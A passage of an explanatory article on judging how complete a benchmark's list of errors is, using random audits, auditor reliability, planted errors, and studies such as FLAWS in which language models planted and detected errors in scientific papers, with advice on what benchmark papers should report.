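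*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a random sample of 300 unflagged claims contains no errors, the upper bound on the error rate among all unflagged claims is about 1%. The number of errors this could leave hidden depends on how many unflagged claims there are. In a benchmark with 10,000 unflagged claims and 400 listed errors, up to about 100 errors could be hidden, so the gold list might contain only 80% of the real errors. With 1,000 unflagged claims, at most about 10 errors would be hidden.

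If the audit does find errors, the estimated error rate can still be imprecise. Six errors in 300 items give an estimate of 2%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%. For 10,000 claims, that means about 70 to 430 hidden errors.

Yu and colleagues did a small audit of this kind for RAGTruth-Enhance, checking 70 randomly chosen answers. Their result implies one wrong label, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could be more than 6%, or about 75 wrong labels among the 1,129 answers they left unchanged.

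#### How reliable the auditors are

These figures assume that the auditors find every error in the items they read. If they find only a share *s*, the upper bound becomes about 3/(*n* × *s*). Cecil and Freedman's first-pass annotators found only 20% of the errors. If auditors with that detection rate found no errors in 300 items, the bound would be 5% instead of 1%, and 10,000 claims could contain about 500 errors.

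False alarms inflate an audit's estimate of missed errors. Auditors who wrongly object to 1% of correct items will report about three errors in 300 items even if there are none. Someone therefore has to check the errors that auditors report too, which can be difficult. When two medical experts judged the same section in Cecil and Freedman's study, their agreement was barely better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.05). Those sections were already disputed, and the paper notes that agreement on a random sample is unknown.

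Auditors should compare each claim with the whole source, one at a time, without seeing the model's candidates. Two auditors can read the same items separately so that the project can compare their lists. The project can also add known errors to the sample to estimate *s*. At two minutes per claim, one auditor needs ten hours for 300 claims, so even a small project could run this audit.

### Planting errors

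To test the whole procedure, the project can plant known errors in the outputs before the model proposes candidates and people filter them as usual. The share of planted errors that reach the final list is an estimate of recall. If the procedure keeps 80 of 100 planted errors and confirms 400 real ones, the estimated number of real errors is 400 / 0.8 = 500. The project then removes the planted errors from the benchmark.

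Planting errors works only if they are as hard to find as real ones. Software engineers tried it in the 1970s, and Briand and colleagues cite the criticism that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones. Two recent benchmarks of errors in scientific papers show how much the result depends on the way the errors are made.

#### FLAWS

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) started with 623 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine learning conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each listed every paper's main claims, then rewrote passages so that one claim no longer held. Each altered version contains one such error, which may affect several passages.

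The models then discarded any of their own errors that they judged invalid or too easy. For each remaining error, a fresh session of the same model read the altered paper and tried to find the error, and the researchers discarded it if the model succeeded. After a final check that the altered paper could still be turned into a PDF, 5% of GPT-5's 9,154 errors and 32% of Gemini's 4,025 remained. The researchers kept one error per paper from each model, which left 713.

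Human annotators examined 59 errors from each model and judged 90% of Gemini's and 97% of GPT-5's to be valid. The others mostly restated the paper's own assumptions or limitations.

Xi and colleagues let each detector report up to ten passages, ranked by importance. The table shows how often the planted error appeared in the top one, three or ten.

| Detector | First passage | First three | First ten |
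|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9% | 19% | 39% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 6% | 16% | 35% |
| Grok 4 | 9% | 16% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 13% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 16% | 20% |

Much of the difference in the last column comes from how many passages each detector reported. Each could report up to ten, but GPT-5 and DeepSeek typically reported nine, while Gemini reported about four. The detectors' results were much closer over the first three passages.

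The filtering removed the easy errors, so GPT-5's 39% isn't an estimate of the share of ordinary errors it would find. A benchmark project that planted errors and filtered them this way would probably underestimate its recall.

#### Errors in the agentic review study

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted 3,365 errors in 74 papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote the errors, which range from a changed sign in an equation to a conclusion that confuses cause and effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then removed those that looked like typos or didn't contradict anything in the paper.

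One of the researchers audited 40 of the remaining errors and judged 33 (82.5%) valid, five ambiguous and two not to be errors. The doubtful cases included garbled numbers and claims that the paper neither supported nor clearly contradicted.

The best system was OpenAIReview, an open-source program that reads a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary. On 24 of the papers, it found 71.6% of the planted errors with GPT-5.5 and 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% with a single prompt for the whole paper. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 found 85% of the errors about experiments but only 47% of the small changes to formulas.

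The invalid errors make these rates uncertain. If 17.5% of all the planted errors were invalid or ambiguous, GPT-5.5's recall on the valid ones could be anywhere from 66%, if it reported all the doubtful ones, to 87%, if it reported none. The 17.5% is itself imprecise because the audit covered only 40 errors.

These results date from June 2026, and the researchers ran the models without their reasoning modes. Current models would probably find more errors. FLAWS has lower rates partly because it tested older models, removed easy errors, and set a limit of ten passages.

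#### Why models may find model-written errors easier

Nguyen and colleagues warn that planted errors may be the kind that language models detect, so recall on them could overstate how well models find the errors that matter to experts. This risk arises because Gemini had to explain how a careful reader could recognize each planted error, and Claude had to confirm that the error contradicted something. An error that neither model could recognize would therefore never have entered the benchmark.

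Asking a model to plant errors could leave out kinds that GPT-4o often missed in FINAL, such as details that are true but unsupported. The model would probably write something false, such as the wrong city, which GPT-4o usually caught. A project that tested GPT-4o with such errors would conclude that it finds nearly all unsupported details.

People can avoid some of this by planting errors modelled on real ones, in the same proportions as the kinds that readers found. They can also measure the model's recall on real errors by finishing their first-pass annotation before the model searches, then calculating the share of the annotated errors that it also finds. Capture-recapture uses the same comparison, so this still gives little information about errors that people tend to miss.

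### Remedies and what each one fixes

An estimate may show that too many errors are missing, or that the list favours the model that proposed the candidates. These problems need different remedies.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A separate human search | Errors that people notice and the model doesn't | Errors that both miss |
| Proposing models from different developers | Errors that only one model misses, and some of the bias toward that model | Errors that all the models miss |
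| Leaving the proposing model out of the ranking | Its direct advantage over other detectors | Every missing error, and possible advantages for similar models |

**A separate human search** is most useful when people and models notice different things. Nguyen and colleagues compared human reviews of 70 papers with comments from three AI systems. On average, the human reviewers and the AI systems both commented on about 7 paragraphs per paper, and the AI systems commented on about 15 others. The human reviewers also raised about 9 broader concerns per paper that no AI system did. But many of those were about novelty or scope, and nobody checked whether the comments were right, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about errors. A separate search also makes it possible to measure the overlap needed for capture-recapture. Its main drawback is the time that careful reading takes.

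**Models from different developers** found more errors together in both studies with planted errors. In Song's experiment, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Claude. A small Gemini model did no better than Claude alone. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, six models together found 83.3%, nearly 12 percentage points more than GPT-5.5. Some of that gain may come from searching more often, since six searches by GPT-5.5 would also have found more than one search.

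There is also evidence that different models make the same mistakes. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors.

**Leaving the proposing model out of the ranking** takes no extra work, but it adds no errors to the list. Xi and colleagues did something similar in FLAWS. Their overall ranking excluded GPT-5's results on errors that GPT-5 had planted, and likewise for Gemini. Both models stayed in the ranking because each was still scored on the errors the other had planted. A benchmark with two proposing models could similarly exclude each model's results on the errors that only it had proposed. A newer model from the same developer as a proposing model might still have an advantage if it notices similar errors.

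A random audit shows which kinds of errors are missing, which can help a project choose between adding a model and having people search. If a second model readily finds most of the missing errors, adding that model is the cheapest remedy. If every model misses them, people need to search for them, perhaps with instructions to look for that kind specifically.

### What a benchmark paper should report

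Readers can judge how complete a gold list is only if the paper reports how the list was built. The table lists the most useful details to report and whether the FINAL paper includes each one.

| Information | What readers can learn from it | In the FINAL paper? |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, model version and number of runs | How hard the model searched, and for what | Prompt and model, but the printed prompt doesn't ask for high recall |
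| Number of candidates | How much checking the list required | No |
| Acceptance rate for each source | The precision of the human and model candidates | No |
| Overlap with human finds | An estimate of the errors still missing | No |
| Dropped items, with reasons | Whether the benchmark leaves out hard cases | Yes |
| Hours of searching and checking | The cost of each added error | No |

Reporting the overlap between two searchers takes little space. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) points out that capture-recapture requires only three totals for the whole dataset: the errors found by the first searcher alone, by the second alone, and by both. A paper should also describe any audit or test with planted errors, including how many items the auditors read and how well they did on known errors.

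Suppose a paper reports that people proposed 36 errors and checkers accepted 30. The model proposed 120 candidates and checkers accepted 40, of which 20 were already on the human list. Checking the model's candidates took four hours. Readers can calculate that 83% of the human candidates and 33% of the model's were real, and that each error the model added took 12 minutes of checking. They can also estimate that the combined list has 50 of about 60 real errors, though this probably overstates its coverage if people and the model tend to notice the same errors.
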